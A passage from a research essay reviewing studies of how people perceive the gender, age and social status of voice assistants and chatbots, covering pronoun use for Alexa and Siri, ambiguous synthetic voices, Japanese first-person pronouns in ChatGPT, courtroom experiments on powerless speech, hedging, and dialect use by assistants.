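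Carolus and colleagues (2016) repeated the tutoring session on a smartphone with the original two topics. Female participants rated the phone more competent, useful and knowledgeable when it had a male voice, while male participants didn't. This differs from the 1997 result, although Schneider counts it as confirmation. The original participants thought each voice better informed about the topic stereotypically associated with its gender, whereas these women preferred the male voice overall. In Schneider's experiment, 121 people talked to a Google Home smart speaker, and their ratings of its competence again depended on the combination of the voice's gender and their own.

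The most recent of these experiments found no effect of gender. In *Voice accentedness, but not gender, affects social responses to a computer tutor* (2024), Jones and Zellou had 85 American students take lessons from a "TutorBot" that used Amazon's synthetic voices. Each student heard a male and a female voice, one giving ten facts about love and the other ten facts about computers. The students rated each tutor's competence, knowledge, helpfulness and likeability from 0 to 100 and took a memory test. The voice's gender made no significant difference to the ratings or test scores, either overall or in combination with the topic.

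The students did respond to the voices. Half the design used voices with a Spanish accent, and students rated those less competent, knowledgeable and helpful. The competence ratings did lean in the stereotypical direction, with the female voice doing relatively better on love and the male voice on computers. This could easily be due to chance (p = 0.11), but the experiment can't rule out a modest effect. It also had no evaluator, so it didn't test the other two stereotypes.

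Gender stereotypes can affect how people judge a talking machine, but the 1997 study probably overstated how large and reliable the effect is. The students in the later study may also have been less prone to stereotyping than those of 1997, or more used to talking machines. The later study can't distinguish between these explanations because it tested only 85 people from one university.

None of this casts doubt on whether listeners hear a gender. People can hear a woman and still not assume that she knows more about love than about computers. Mooshammer and Etzrodt's listeners rated three voices on task-related traits, which are stereotypically male, and on warm, expressive traits, which are stereotypically female. They rated the female voice the most expressive, as the stereotype predicts, but they rated all three voices higher on the task-related traits than on the expressive ones. Perhaps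 people expect an assistant to be good at tasks whatever its gender.

### What people called Alexa, Siri and Google Assistant

Experiments tell people to judge a voice, whereas the pronouns in product reviews show what users say unprompted. Abercrombie, Cercas Curry and colleagues (2021), in *Alexa, Google, Siri*, collected 39,123 English-language reviews and Reddit posts about the three leading voice assistants of the time. They used a program that works out which noun a pronoun stands for, then counted the pronouns that referred to each assistant. Here are the percentages, which don't all add up to exactly 100:

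| Assistant and source | He | She | They (singular) | It |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alexa, Amazon reviews | 0 | 70 | 4 | 27 |
| Alexa, Google Play reviews | 0.1 | 77 | 3 | 20 |
| Alexa, Reddit | 0.5 | 75 | 5 | 20 |
| Siri, Reddit | 6 | 81 | 3 | 11 |
| Google Assistant, Google Play reviews | 6 | 37 | 3 | 55 |
| Google Assistant, Reddit | 4 | 11 | 5 | 80 |

The companies said that their assistants had no gender, but most users of Siri and Alexa evidently weren't persuaded. When the researchers asked Siri about its gender, it described itself as "gender-less, like cacti and certain species of fish". Critics, including UNESCO in a 2019 report, had objected to female voices as the default, and Apple and Google advised developers against gendering the assistants.

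An assistant's name seems to matter a lot to whether people view it as female, although Abercrombie and colleagues conclude that people tend to view these systems as female regardless of their names and branding. Alexa and Google Assistant both had a female voice by default. In their data, "she" made up at least 70% of the pronouns for Alexa, which has a woman's name, but at most 37% of those for Google Assistant, which is named after a job. The products differed in other ways too, so the name may not explain the whole gap.

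The voice probably had some influence as well. Alexa had no male voice, and almost nobody called it "he". Siri and Google Assistant both offered one, and "he" made up about 4–6% of the pronouns people used for them. One Google Assistant user wrote that "he is developing a personality". We don't know which voice each writer had chosen, but the pattern is what we would expect if some people switched to the male voice and then started saying "he".

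The pronoun a user chooses for an assistant is only rough evidence of the gender they attribute to it. Some English speakers call a ship "she" without finding anything feminine about it, and a user may call an assistant "it" even if it sounds like a woman. Answers to direct questions were less one-sided than the reviews. Mooshammer and Etzrodt cite a 2022 study by Fortunati and colleagues in which 20% of participants labelled Alexa as neutral or as something other than male, female or neutral. Half of the participants talked about Alexa without gendered language.

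These figures are dated. Abercrombie and colleagues collected their texts in March 2021, before ChatGPT was released, and the assistants they studied gave many stock answers. Siri said it had no answer to more than half of their test questions. Users of today's assistants have much more conversation to judge by, so the default voice and the name may influence their judgments less.

### Ambiguous and genderless voices

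Some designers have tried to avoid the problem by changing the voice. A gender-ambiguous voice, which mixes masculine and feminine cues or falls between them, is different from a genderless voice, which people hear as having no gender. Engineers can make a voice ambiguous by adjusting its pitch and formants, but they need listeners to tell them whether it is genderless.

In 2019, the organisers of Copenhagen Pride and the creative agency Virtue presented Q, the best-known attempt at a genderless assistant voice, as the first of its kind. Its makers recorded people of several gender identities, then altered a voice electronically until its pitch lay between 145 and 175 hertz. Mooshammer and Etzrodt give a similar range, 145–165 hertz, for human voices whose gender is relatively ambiguous. Apple later added a gender-ambiguous voice to the English-language Siri.

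In a 2020 essay, *Gender Ambiguous, not Genderless*, the researcher Selina Sutton objected to calling voices like Q's genderless. She argued that if the sound leaves the gender open, listeners will infer it from other cues, such as the object the voice comes from, its brand and name, and the topic. A voice halfway between male and female might then seem male when talking about engines and female when talking about babies. The pronouns used for Google Assistant are consistent with her point about names, although its voice was not ambiguous.

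Q's listening test supports her distinction. Two of its producers said that about half of 4,500 listeners rated the voice as ambiguous on a five-point scale, while the rest split evenly between male and female. The average rating would therefore fall in the middle of the scale, even though about half of the listeners didn't place Q there.

Mooshammer and Etzrodt ran a more controlled test in 2020 with 343 German-speaking participants. They made male, female and ambiguous voices by changing the pitch and formants of a single synthetic voice, which ruled out differences in pronunciation between speakers. They chose the final versions after a pretest. Each participant heard one voice, introduced as a new assistant called Kim, a unisex name in Germany. The voice stated a fact about a masculine topic (airplanes), a feminine one (love) or a neutral one (penguins). Participants then rated the voice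 from 1 for male to 5 for female, where 3 meant "neither" or "I cannot judge".

The 113 people who heard the ambiguous voice rated it 2.82 on average, close to the midpoint of the five-point scale. But only 20% chose the midpoint, while 46% heard the voice as male to some degree and 34% as female to some degree. The standard deviation was 1.26, compared with 1.41 if the answers had been spread evenly over all five options. Most of those who heard a gender chose a milder answer, so they did notice the voice was unusual. About a quarter of all listeners chose one of the extremes.

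This disagreement is more striking than the one over Fadaei and colleagues' neutral chats, because those chats all differed, while these listeners all heard the same voice read one of three short texts. Listeners agreed almost completely about the male and female versions, so the disagreement doesn't come from synthetic speech in general.

Mooshammer and Etzrodt examined why some listeners heard the voice as male and others as female. Listeners' own gender made no difference, and neither did their beliefs about which household and relationship tasks suit men or women. Older listeners heard the voice as slightly more female, but the effect was barely significant (p = 0.048).

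The results for the topic are harder to interpret. Whether Kim talked about airplanes, love or penguins had no significant effect on the gender people heard (p = 0.36). But people who considered their topic feminine rated the voice about two points more female than those who considered theirs masculine. Mooshammer and Etzrodt take this as support for Sutton's hypothesis that listeners use context to assign a gender.

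I would put more weight on the first result, because the researchers assigned the topics at random, whereas the participants formed their own opinions of them. Someone who took the voice for a woman's may have found penguins more feminine as a result of hearing it talk about them. With fewer than 40 listeners per topic, though, the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect. The experiment supports Sutton's claim that an ambiguous voice isn't genderless much better than it supports her explanation of how listeners decide on a gender.

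Even the 20% who chose the midpoint may not have heard a genderless voice. Listeners could choose it because they heard no gender, heard both or couldn't decide, and a single scale from male to female can't separate these reasons. Rosi and McGettigan describe experiments by Hope and Lilley that used three scales, one for masculinity, one for femininity and one for some other gender, so a listener could rate a voice high on both masculinity and femininity, or low on all three. Hope and Lilley found that transgender, non-binary and other gender-diverse listeners distinguished more kinds of voice than cisgender listeners did, so whether a voice sounds ambiguous depends partly on the listener.

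## Age inferred from wording and voice

Researchers have studied the perceived age of assistants far less than their perceived gender. The clearest experiment on age is in Japanese, where changing only the word for "I" can make a speaker seem decades older.

### Ten Japanese words for "I"

English speakers call themselves "I" at every age, while Japanese speakers choose among many first-person pronouns according to gender, age, region and formality. Children learn these associations early. Teachers and textbooks have taught boys to call themselves "boku" and girls to call themselves "watashi", and some young feminists adopted "boku" in protest.

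In *Silver-Tongued and Sundry*, Fujii, Seaborn and Steeds (2024) tested whether a pronoun alone could change how people perceive ChatGPT. In August 2023 they recruited 201 people online, 99 from Kanto (the region around Tokyo) and 102 from Kinki (the region around Osaka and Kyoto). Each participant watched ten silent screen recordings of about 30 seconds each, in random order. In the recordings, a user asked ChatGPT for facts about Mount Fuji, for a memory of the seaside, or about its own taste in sushi. Participants' dates of birth determined which of these three conversations they saw.

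The researchers told ChatGPT to use a different pronoun in each recording and include it in every reply. They kept the sentence endings neutral and discarded any instructions that made ChatGPT play up a stereotype. This comes close to a matched-guise test, but the wording varied slightly because ChatGPT generated each conversation afresh.

After each clip, participants chose a gender and an age for "the AI" and described the persona that came to mind. The ages ran from "child" to "older adult" (65 and over), and people could also answer "ageless", so nobody had to invent an age. These are the results for six of the pronouns:

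| Pronoun | Whom Japanese speakers associate with it | How ChatGPT came across |
|---|---|---|
| Washi | Old men, although women in the countryside say it too | Older, masculine, casual |
| Uchi | Women in the countryside and, more recently, female students in cities | Young, feminine, casual, rural |
| Watakushi | Anyone on a formal occasion | Middle-aged, formal, no single gender |
| Atakushi | Women on a formal occasion | Adult, feminine, formal |
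| Jibun | Soldiers originally, now sometimes young men being formal | Adult, masculine, formal |
| Watashi, written in kanji | Anyone in public | Mostly ambiguous or genderless, sometimes feminine |

Writers can spell "watashi" in kanji, the characters Japanese borrowed from Chinese, or in a phonetic script, which participants found more feminine. The kanji version is supposed to be neutral, and most participants called it ambiguous or genderless. But a sizable share called it feminine and very few called it masculine, the opposite of the male default in English. One possible reason is that ChatGPT is polite, and Japanese stereotypes link politeness with women. Another is that 121 of the 201 participants were women, who may have read their own gender into a neutral text.

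### How strong the effect of "washi" was

The result for "washi" looks almost absurdly strong. The researchers compared the ages people gave for each pronoun with the ages they gave for "watashi", using the chi-square statistic:

χ² = Σ (o − e)² / e

For each age category, o is the number of people who chose it for "washi", and e is the number who would have chosen it if they had answered as they did for "watashi". The total for "washi" was 18,326, which gives an effect size of 9.55 on a measure where 0.5 counts as large.

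The figure is so high because the formula divides by e, which is very small when hardly anyone calls the "watashi" version an older adult. The researchers warn that they may have overstated the effect for this reason. Still, a handful of "older adult" answers for "washi" couldn't produce such a high figure. If one person called the "watashi" version an older adult, about 136 of the 201 must have said so about "washi", and if two people did, about 190 must have. The effect size means little, but "washi" does seem to have made most participants think of an old speaker.

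### Age, gender, region and formality together

Participants inferred age and gender together from a single pronoun, along with a register and sometimes a region. "Uchi" brought to mind a young countrywoman chatting, and "watakushi" a well-mannered, middle-aged person.

Formality doesn't directly indicate age, since a casual speaker can seem young or old. "Watakushi" and "washi" both made ChatGPT seem older, but participants described the "watakushi" persona as formal 124 times and casual 5 times, and the "washi" persona as formal 21 times and casual 49 times.

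The evidence on region is weaker. Participants didn't choose a region from a list, so one researcher counted the descriptions that sounded rural or urban. The researchers call "washi" the strongest combined persona, an older man from the countryside who speaks informally. But only nine descriptions of "washi" sounded rural, compared with 62 for "uchi", which the researchers had expected to suggest no region.

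They had also expected people in Kinki, which they treat as the more rural region, to find "washi" less masculine than "boku" or "ore" (another masculine pronoun), because older women in the countryside use "washi". People in Kinki did not find it less masculine. As with the particle "wa", listeners may have learned who says "washi" more from the media than from their neighbours.

These results probably exaggerate the effect of a pronoun in ordinary use. Participants saw ten versions in a row and could easily notice what was changing, whereas someone who uses one assistant has nothing to compare it with. ChatGPT also had to use the pronoun in every reply, although Japanese speakers often leave it out. Participants only watched recordings of a 2023 model, and about two-thirds had never used a chat AI.

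Fujii, Seaborn and colleagues (2025), in *Inter(sectional) Alia(s)*, have since studied Japanese pronouns in ChatGPT's spoken voices. They again found that perceptions of age and formality were linked to gender, especially for "boku" and "watakushi". Schools prescribe "boku" for boys, so it can suggest youth as well as masculinity. Human speakers use these associations too. *Establishing a Unique Social Identity in the Entertainment Industry* (2025) describes how the Japanese artist Ano, a woman, combines "boku" with a cute, childlike tone of voice to create her persona.

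### Age in English wording

English has no pronoun that signals a speaker's age as "washi" does in Japanese, so readers infer age from other cues, sometimes unprompted. Fadaei and colleagues asked participants only about gender, yet the remarks about a teenage girl and a "sixth grade soccer mom" also imply an age. American sixth-graders are about 11 or 12, so their mothers are mostly in their thirties and forties.

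As in the Japanese experiment, the age was one part of a social type. But these are two remarks from more than 5,000 chats, and we don't know how many other participants had an age in mind.

The best evidence on specific cues still comes from a study by Flekova and colleagues, in which people reading tweets associated slang and "I" with younger writers and long words with older ones. Going by those cues, "once a month lol, any more and the roots die" should sound younger than "a cactus requires water once per month".

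Emoji and punctuation probably also affect how old an assistant seems. A reader may well picture someone young behind a message with no capitals or full stops, but there is little evidence on whether readers use these cues to judge an assistant's age. Fadaei and colleagues' instructions banned emoji, so their experiment can't show whether emoji have this effect.

Age cues also go out of date, unlike most gender cues. People drop some forms as they grow up but keep others for life, so slang that sounded young in 1970 can now make a speaker sound seventy. "Uchi" has been changing too, since city students took up the word, which people associated with countrywomen. Any list of young-sounding words for an assistant would need regular revision.

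### Formal and informal wording for older listeners

In *Like My Aunt Dorothy*, Chin, Desai and colleagues (2023) tested how formal wording affects the way people describe a voice assistant. Thirty-four middle-aged adults (50 to 64) and 24 older adults (65 to 80) each spent about an hour alone with a smart speaker in a simulated home. The speaker introduced itself as RAVA and guided them through games on a tablet. Participants learned only at the end that a researcher in another room had been playing RAVA's lines from a script.

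All participants heard the same synthetic female voice, but half of each age group got formal wording and half informal. When participants gave their names, the formal version replied, "RAVA is pleased to make your acquaintance", and the informal one, "Nice, I am excited to meet you." Afterwards, the researchers asked participants to complete the sentence "RAVA is like a ...".

Most of the answers compared RAVA to a person or a smart machine, such as Alexa or HAL 9000 from *2001: A Space Odyssey*. Older adults who compared it to a person mostly likened the formal version to professionals, such as librarians and teachers, and the informal one to people close to them, such as a spouse, a big brother or "my aunt Dorothy". Middle-aged adults made about the same comparisons for both versions.

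Those answers concern closeness more than age. The relatives older adults named for the informal version included an aunt and a child, so informality didn't simply make RAVA sound young. Even a "big brother" would be an old man if the participant were 72. One participant compared RAVA to an annoying 10-year-old, but Chin and colleagues sorted the answers by relationship and didn't ask how old RAVA seemed.

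The two versions also differed less in formality than their names suggest. On a scale from 1 (informal) to 7 (formal), 145 other people who heard recordings rated the formal version 5.27 on average and the informal one 3.99, close to the midpoint of 4. The formal RAVA also avoided "I" and called itself by name, which may account for some of its distance.

Older adults were more willing to keep using the informal version, while middle-aged adults had no clear preference. Only about a dozen older adults heard each version, so the difference between the age groups needs a larger test.

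### Age in a voice

A child's voice is easy to recognise, partly because children have short vocal tracts. In the tube model, a 12-centimetre tract, roughly the length of a young child's, resonates at about 730, 2,190 and 3,650 hertz. The lowest of these is about 25% higher than a woman's lowest resonance. This cue mostly disappears once people stop growing, so listeners have to judge adults' ages by less reliable cues, such as pitch, pace, hoarseness and tremor.

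Judging age by ear is hard even with human speakers. In *Perceptual Evaluation of the Effectiveness of Voice Disguise by Age Modification* (2018), which calls it "a difficult task", listeners sorted speakers into five age groups. The speakers sometimes made this harder by imitating an old person or a child.

Pias, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of Perceived Tone, Age, and Gender on Voice Assistant Persuasiveness*, had the same difficulty with synthetic voices. They varied pitch and pace to make male and female voices that would sound 20 to 30, 40 to 50 or 60 to 70 years old, since listeners tend to hear higher voices as younger. Pilot listeners had trouble recognising the oldest group, so the researchers dropped it. Another 78 people then sorted the remaining voices into younger and middle-aged adults. By comparison, Mooshammer and Etzrodt's listeners had almost no trouble telling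 ordinary male and female synthetic voices apart.

Pitch is also the strongest cue to gender, so designers who lower a female voice to make it sound older make it sound more like a man's. Boys and girls sound much alike until puberty, so a childlike voice may not reveal the speaker's gender. In *Kawaii Game Vocalics*, Seaborn and Nam (2023) had 157 people judge 18 voices of cute characters from Japanese games. They found links between perceived age and perceived gender, particularly among voices that seemed youthful, ageless or of no clear gender.

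### The ages people give a talking assistant

*A Cross Community Agenda for Speech AI* (2026) names race, gender and region, but not age, as identities that listeners readily assign to synthetic speech. Ravi, Stevens and colleagues (2026) did ask about age in a small experiment, reported in *Exploring How Agent Voice Accents Shape Human-AI Collaboration in K-12 Group Learning*. They had 33 schoolteachers work in groups of three with an AI called Phoenix, which joined their discussion about surviving a shipwreck. The researchers introduced Phoenix as a 30-year-old and gave it an Indian, British or African American accent, depending on the group. The sound failed for two groups, so those teachers only read its words on a screen.

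The teachers then drew Phoenix and gave it an age:

| How Phoenix spoke | Ages the teachers gave |
|---|---|
| African American accent (6 teachers) | 32 on average among the five who drew a person, none from the sixth |
| Indian accent (11) | 40 on average among the seven who drew a person; the others included 23, 30 and "old" |
| British accent (10) | From a four-year-old to the mid-40s; four gave no age |
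| Text only (6) | 50 from the one who drew a person, 38 on average from three others; two gave no age |

Many teachers didn't settle on the age they had been told. Four of the six who only read Phoenix's words gave it an age, averaging about 41. The wording or the situation may have suggested someone older than 30, but with four people this could easily be chance.

Nine of the ten teachers who heard the British accent drew a machine, and teachers who drew machines often declined to give an age or gave a broad range. Assigning an age seems to depend on picturing a person more than assigning a gender does, perhaps because people are used to machines with female voices but not to machines with a human age. We can't attribute the differences in perceived age to the accents themselves, because each accent came from a different synthetic voice. Teachers in the same group had also heard each other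 talk about Phoenix, so their answers weren't independent.

### Whether the age of a voice matters to users

The age users prefer in a voice depends on their own age. In *Identifying synthetic voices qualities for conversational agents* (2022), participants chose their preferred age range for a voice, from 19–28 up to 59 and over. Male adolescents' average choice fell between the two youngest ranges. Older men's average fell between 39–48 and 49–58, and older women preferred somewhat younger voices than older men did. Middle-aged men wanted an older voice than adolescents did, but one younger than themselves.

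Pias and colleagues tested whether a voice's age affects how persuasive it is. They had 335 people imagine shopping with a voice assistant and listen to it read product reviews. Each person heard one type of voice, younger or middle-aged and male or female. The middle-aged female voice was less persuasive than the middle-aged male and younger female voices, by about 0.4 standard deviations. The researchers conclude that those two voices were the most persuasive of all, but their comparisons of individual pairs support only the narrower finding. Sounding older therefore made the female voice less persuasive, but not the male one.

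Some listeners explained their ratings in terms of age. One inferred experience from a middle-aged male voice, saying, "It sounded like he had been doing this for a while." But the researchers made voices sound older partly by lowering their pitch, and a low voice can seem confident at any age. To separate the effects of age and pitch, they would need voices that differ in perceived age but have the same pitch.

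## Status inferred from hedging, directness and dialect

The listener who thought a middle-aged voice "had been doing this for a while" inferred the speaker's experience from their age. Experience is part of status, which covers several judgements that are easy to confuse. Expertise is how well the speaker knows the subject. Rank is whether the speaker gives orders or takes them. Social class covers education, region and ethnicity, as far as a listener can guess them.

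Status can mean knowledge, rank or social class, and a speaker can be high on one and low on another. Jeeves, the valet in P. G. Wodehouse's comic novels, knows more than his employer and speaks better English, but ranks below him. A factory owner with a strong regional accent has high rank and may sound working-class. Most research on hedging measures some mixture of the three, so it helps to check which one listeners were judging for each result.

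### From "women's language" to powerless style

*"Women's Language" in Supreme Court Oral Arguments* (Núñez, Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports that Lakoff's 1973 list of the features of "women's language" included hedges, tag questions, very polite forms, "empty" adjectives such as "lovely", and precise colour words such as "mauve". Lakoff thought that people would ridicule a girl who refused to talk like a lady, but would think her incapable of serious discussion if she learned to.

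The anthropologist William O'Barr and his colleagues looked for the style in court by recording every criminal trial in the Superior Court of Durham County, North Carolina, in the summer of 1974. They collected more than 150 hours of tape. *The Power of Language*, by Conley, O'Barr and Lind, illustrates what they heard with two versions of a witness's answer when asked how long an ambulance took to arrive. One begins, "Oh, it seems like it was about, uh, twenty minutes," and the other begins, "Twenty minutes."

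Poor and uneducated witnesses were the most likely to use many hedges, hesitations, tag questions and very polite forms. Women talked this way more than men, but expert witnesses of both sexes mostly didn't, and neither did well-educated men in white-collar jobs. O'Barr and Bowman Atkins concluded that the style might have more to do with social powerlessness than with sex, and researchers have since called it "powerless style". Most also include intensifiers such as "very" and "definitely" in the style. These should strengthen a claim, but a speaker who uses them constantly can seem to expect disbelief without them.

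The Durham trials can't show which kind of status mattered. O'Barr and Atkins counted both a person's standing in society and the standing the court gave them as status. A pathologist giving evidence has expertise, a long education and the court's respect, while an uneducated bystander may have none of these.

The US Supreme Court is a better place to study rank alone because everyone who speaks there is a highly educated lawyer, but the Justices decide the case and the advocates have to persuade them. Núñez and colleagues searched the transcripts of 6,063 oral arguments from 1955 to 2024 for hedges, hesitations, intensifiers and polite forms. Women used these about 8% more often than men. But Justices used them more often than advocates of the same gender, the opposite of what we would expect if low rank produced the style.

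Rehearsal may explain some of this. Advocates practise for weeks, and in their opening statements they used hesitations and intensifiers about half as often as in the rest of the argument. Justices can think aloud because of their rank. The word lists may also explain some of it, since they include "so", "now" and "well" as hesitations, and a Justice might use any of these just to start a question. So the study is good evidence against a simple link between low rank and powerless style, but weaker evidence that powerful people hedge more.

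Meta-analyses have mostly compared men with women and provide little direct evidence about status. In *Sex Differences in Powerful/Powerless Language Use*, Grob and Allen (1996) combined 30 studies with 3,012 participants and found that men used more powerful language, in line with the small gap in tentative speech that Leaper and Robnett later reported. They infer from this that men seem more credible than women, but that also requires listeners to think less of people who use powerless language, which counts of usage don't measure.

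### The courtroom experiment

Erickson, Lind, Johnson and O'Barr tested this in a well-known experiment published in 1978. Conley and colleagues, who belonged to the same project, describe the method. The researchers took the testimony of a real witness who had spoken in a strongly powerless style and had actors record it, first as spoken and then without most of the powerless features. The facts stayed the same, as in a matched-guise test. One pair of recordings had a female witness and another pair had a male one.

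Ninety-six students at the University of North Carolina each heard one of the four tapes. They learned that a patient had died after an ambulance collided with a car, that the family was suing, and that the witness was a friend who had been riding in the ambulance. They then rated the witness from −5 to +5:

| Rating | Woman, powerful | Woman, powerless | Man, powerful | Man, powerless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
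| Convincing | 3.00 | 1.65 | 3.52 | 2.09 |
| Truthful | 3.70 | 1.88 | 4.24 | 2.86 |
| Competent | 2.61 | 0.85 | 2.44 | 0.18 |
| Intelligent | 2.57 | −0.23 | 1.80 | 0.18 |
| Trustworthy | 3.04 | 1.65 | 3.48 | 2.00 |

The powerful version did better on every question, by 1.4 to 2.8 points. Nine of the ten differences were statistically significant, and the tenth (how convincing the woman was) fell just short. Style affected perceived ability most, changing ratings of competence and intelligence by an average of about 2.1 points, compared with about 1.5 for truthfulness and trustworthiness.

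These are large differences for a change that didn't alter the facts, but it isn't clear what the students were reacting to. Nobody asked them about the witness's job, schooling or income. They may have pictured a poor, uneducated person and marked her down for it, or they may have thought she sounded unsure of what she had seen, which would make a lower rating fairly sensible. The drop in perceived intelligence is harder to defend, since an intelligent person can be unsure how long an ambulance took.

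The experiment also can't show whether listeners judge women or men more harshly for the powerless style. The researchers toned down the man's powerless version, which had 51 hesitations to the woman's 73, because they thought a faithful copy would sound abnormal from a man.

The 73 hesitations make the result hard to apply to an assistant's text, because the woman's powerless tape contained only 22 hedges and a chatbot doesn't type "uh". Later experiments help a little. *The Effects of Hedges and Hesitations On Impression Formation* (1987) varied the two features separately in another simulated trial and found that witnesses who used few of either seemed the most authoritative. Areni and Sparks, in *Language power and persuasion*, found that powerful and powerless wording affected people's attitudes to a new electronic product in print as well as on videotape. So the effect doesn't require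 a halting voice, although their powerless version still combined many features.

Listeners' prior knowledge of the speaker also matters. *The Effects of Powerful and Powerless Speech Styles and Speaker Expertise* (1998) reports that the effect of hedges on a speaker's apparent authority depended on how expert the speaker was. Listeners have to guess a witness's expertise from the wording unless they have other information, such as the witness's qualifications.

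### What a hedge can mean

The same hedge may express uncertainty, politeness or low rank. UC Davis quotes a woman in Palomares's e-mail experiment who believed she was telling a man how to change a flat tyre. She wrote, "I think they start out by raising the whole car", then wondered whether it might be only the one wheel. She may not have known, or she may have known but felt awkward about lecturing a stranger or assumed that a man would know better.

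Benjamin Franklin hedged on purpose, though he was neither unsure of himself nor anyone's subordinate. In his autobiography, which Núñez and colleagues quote, he recalls stating his opinions modestly because that got them "a readier reception".

Listeners can interpret a hedge more easily once they have heard more from the same speaker. Someone who hedges out of uncertainty will do so on hard questions but not on easy ones. Someone who hedges out of politeness will do so most when the news is unwelcome, however certain it is. For example, an editor who writes "you might want to look at paragraph two again" is sure that the paragraph needs another look. Someone who hedges because of rank will do so with a boss but not with an intern. Users can check whether an assistant hedges more on hard questions by asking it both easy and hard ones. They can't easily check whether it hedges according to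 rank, because they rarely see it talk to anyone else.

Suppose a user describes a cactus with a soft brown base. The assistant is 70% sure that the cause is root rot, in the sense that it would be right in about seven out of ten such cases. It could express this in several ways:

| Wording | Answer |
|---|---|
| A number | "There's about a 70% chance that this is root rot." |
| "I think" | "I think this is root rot." |
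| An apology | "I'm sorry, I could easily be wrong, but this might be root rot." |

A figure of 70% expresses only uncertainty, and the user can decide whether that chance justifies repotting the plant. The answer also resembles a weather forecast or a surgeon's estimate, so it will probably suggest expertise, whether or not the assistant has any.

Users have to guess how sure an assistant is when it says "I think". One user might take it to mean 90% sure and another 60%. A third might ignore it, since people often say "I think" out of courtesy when they have no doubt.

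The apology gives the user the least information about the cactus. "Could easily be wrong" and "might" both suggest a probability below 70%, so the user may underestimate the chance of rot. Most of the sentence is about the relationship between the speaker and the listener. The speaker asks forgiveness for a mistake that hasn't happened yet, as people tend to do with someone who could make trouble for them. A listener who would take the speaker for a specialist after hearing the number may well take them for a nervous trainee after hearing the apology, although the assistant knows the same amount in both cases.

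All this assumes that the assistant's wording reflects its chance of being right. *Mirages. On Anthropomorphism in Dialogue Systems* (Abercrombie, Cercas Curry and colleagues, 2023) cites work by Mielke and colleagues (2022), who found that confident wording was a poor guide to whether a system would answer general-knowledge questions correctly. Mielke and colleagues trained a system to add phrases such as "I'm not sure but" when it was likely to be wrong. If a system's hedges don't depend on its chance of being wrong, they are a habit of style, and users who read them as signs of uncertainty are mistaken. Abercrombie and colleagues see a drawback even in accurate hedges, which make a system seem more human.

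### Mixed signals from assistants

Abercrombie and colleagues describe two roles that conversational systems tend to fall into. One is subservience, because companies mostly design them as secretaries or servants. The other is "unqualified expertise". Systems have offered diagnoses and treatment plans in reply to medical questions, and they give one answer where a search engine would give a list of pages.

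The two roles come from different stages of development. A language model first learns from a very large amount of text, much of it edited prose by people who knew their subject, and picks up their vocabulary and fluency. Developers then train the model to follow instructions and be considerate. As a result, a model can write three paragraphs on kidney function that could have come from a textbook, but begin them with "Great question!" and reply "Sorry for the confusion!" as soon as the user objects.

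A doctor who thanked patients for every question and withdrew a diagnosis as soon as they seemed displeased would confuse them and soon lose their confidence. Users may be more forgiving of an assistant because they can attribute its courtesy to its job, just as diners don't assume that a waiter who apologizes knows nothing about the food.

There is some evidence that listeners make allowances of this kind. In another of the Durham experiments, Conley and colleagues compared witnesses who told their story at length with witnesses who gave the same facts in short answers to many questions. Where the style made a substantial difference, listeners rated witnesses who spoke at length more favorably. Undergraduates rated a male witness's competence at 1.58 when he spoke at length and at −0.29 when he gave short answers. Further analysis suggested that this was partly because they took the long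 answers as a sign that the lawyer trusted the witness, and adjusted their own opinion to match. Similarly, a user who has told an assistant to keep its answers short could attribute their shortness to the instruction rather than to a brusque personality.

An apology doesn't always make a system seem less capable, either. Abercrombie and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Mahmood and colleagues in which a system that accepted responsibility for an error seemed more intelligent and likeable when it sounded more sincere. This may differ from the courtroom results, in which polite forms counted against speakers, because the system had made an error that called for an apology.

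For these reasons, it would be a mistake to infer an assistant's status by counting its powerless language features. A user can easily attribute high expertise and low rank to it at the same time. Interpretation is harder when the user needs to know whether a phrase reflects the assistant's expertise or its rank. For example, "You may be right" can mean that the evidence is balanced or that the assistant is deferring to the person in charge.

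### Standard English and social class

Listeners can infer much more about a speaker's schooling from dialect than from hedging. Schools teach and publishers print the standard form of a language, and listeners tend to hear it as educated and as coming from nowhere in particular. Basoah, Reinecke and colleagues (2025) point out in *Not Like Us, Hunty* that standard American English also belongs to a particular region, and that people associate it with straight white men. Listeners don't notice its regional origin because they are so used to hearing it.

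Nearly all assistants write in the standard language by default. Most synthetic voices also imitate the local standard accent, according to Abercrombie and colleagues, who object that this reinforces ideas about which accents deserve respect. Departing from the standard can make an assistant seem less capable. The American students who rated Spanish-accented computer tutors as less competent and knowledgeable had heard them teach the same kind of simple facts as the other tutors. The students seem to have confused two kinds of status by inferring the speaker's expertise from the speaker's background.

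Formal vocabulary alone doesn't make a speaker sound educated. One of the Durham witnesses was an assistant ambulance attendant with very little first-aid training. He turned "three days" into "seventy-two hours", called a woman "comatose" when she had only been knocked out, and said he was "not cognizant" of things he had forgotten. Conley and colleagues call this style "hypercorrect" and describe it as stilted. The attendant was presumably trying to convey expertise, but a listener who noticed the errors could infer that he had little schooling. Assistants can be stilted too, but they seldom misuse a word like "comatose", so users are more likely to take their formality as a sign of education.

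### Assistants that use African American English or queer slang

People might prefer an assistant that talks as they do if standard English sounds to them like somebody else's language. Basoah and colleagues tested this with speakers of two varieties of American English, African American English and Queer slang. African American English is a dialect spoken mainly by Black Americans, with its own pronunciation and consistent grammar. For example, "she be working" means that she usually works. Queer slang is closer to standard English and consists mostly of words and phrases from LGBTQ+ communities, many of which originated with Black speakers.

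The researchers recruited 498 Black Americans who knew African American English and 487 LGBTQ+ people who knew queer slang. Each participant watched two short videos designed to test attention, including the famous one in which a gorilla walks through a basketball game, and answered hard questions about details, such as the colour of a woman's watch. An "LLM agent" that used standard English suggested answers for one video, and another that used the participant's own variety suggested answers for the other. Participants could accept each suggestion or choose "I'll figure it out myself".

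The researchers wrote the suggestions in advance with the help of language models, and kept the sociolect phrases that at least four out of five online judges recognised as belonging to the right variety. Each suggestion combined a friendly offer of help with a hedge such as "I would say it's", but left out the answer, so participants could judge it only by its style.

Here is how the two versions compared, with differences in standard deviations:

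| Measure | African American English speakers | Queer slang speakers |
|---|---|---|
| Accepting suggestions | Standard higher (0.12) | No significant difference (0.08) |
| Trust | Standard higher (0.19) | No significant difference (0.03) |
| Satisfaction | Standard higher (0.20) | No significant difference (0.07) |
| Frustration | Standard less frustrating (0.21) | Standard less frustrating (0.25) |
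| Sense of someone being there | No significant difference (0.05) | Slang higher (0.23) |
| Which one they preferred | Standard (0.44) | No significant difference (0.01) |

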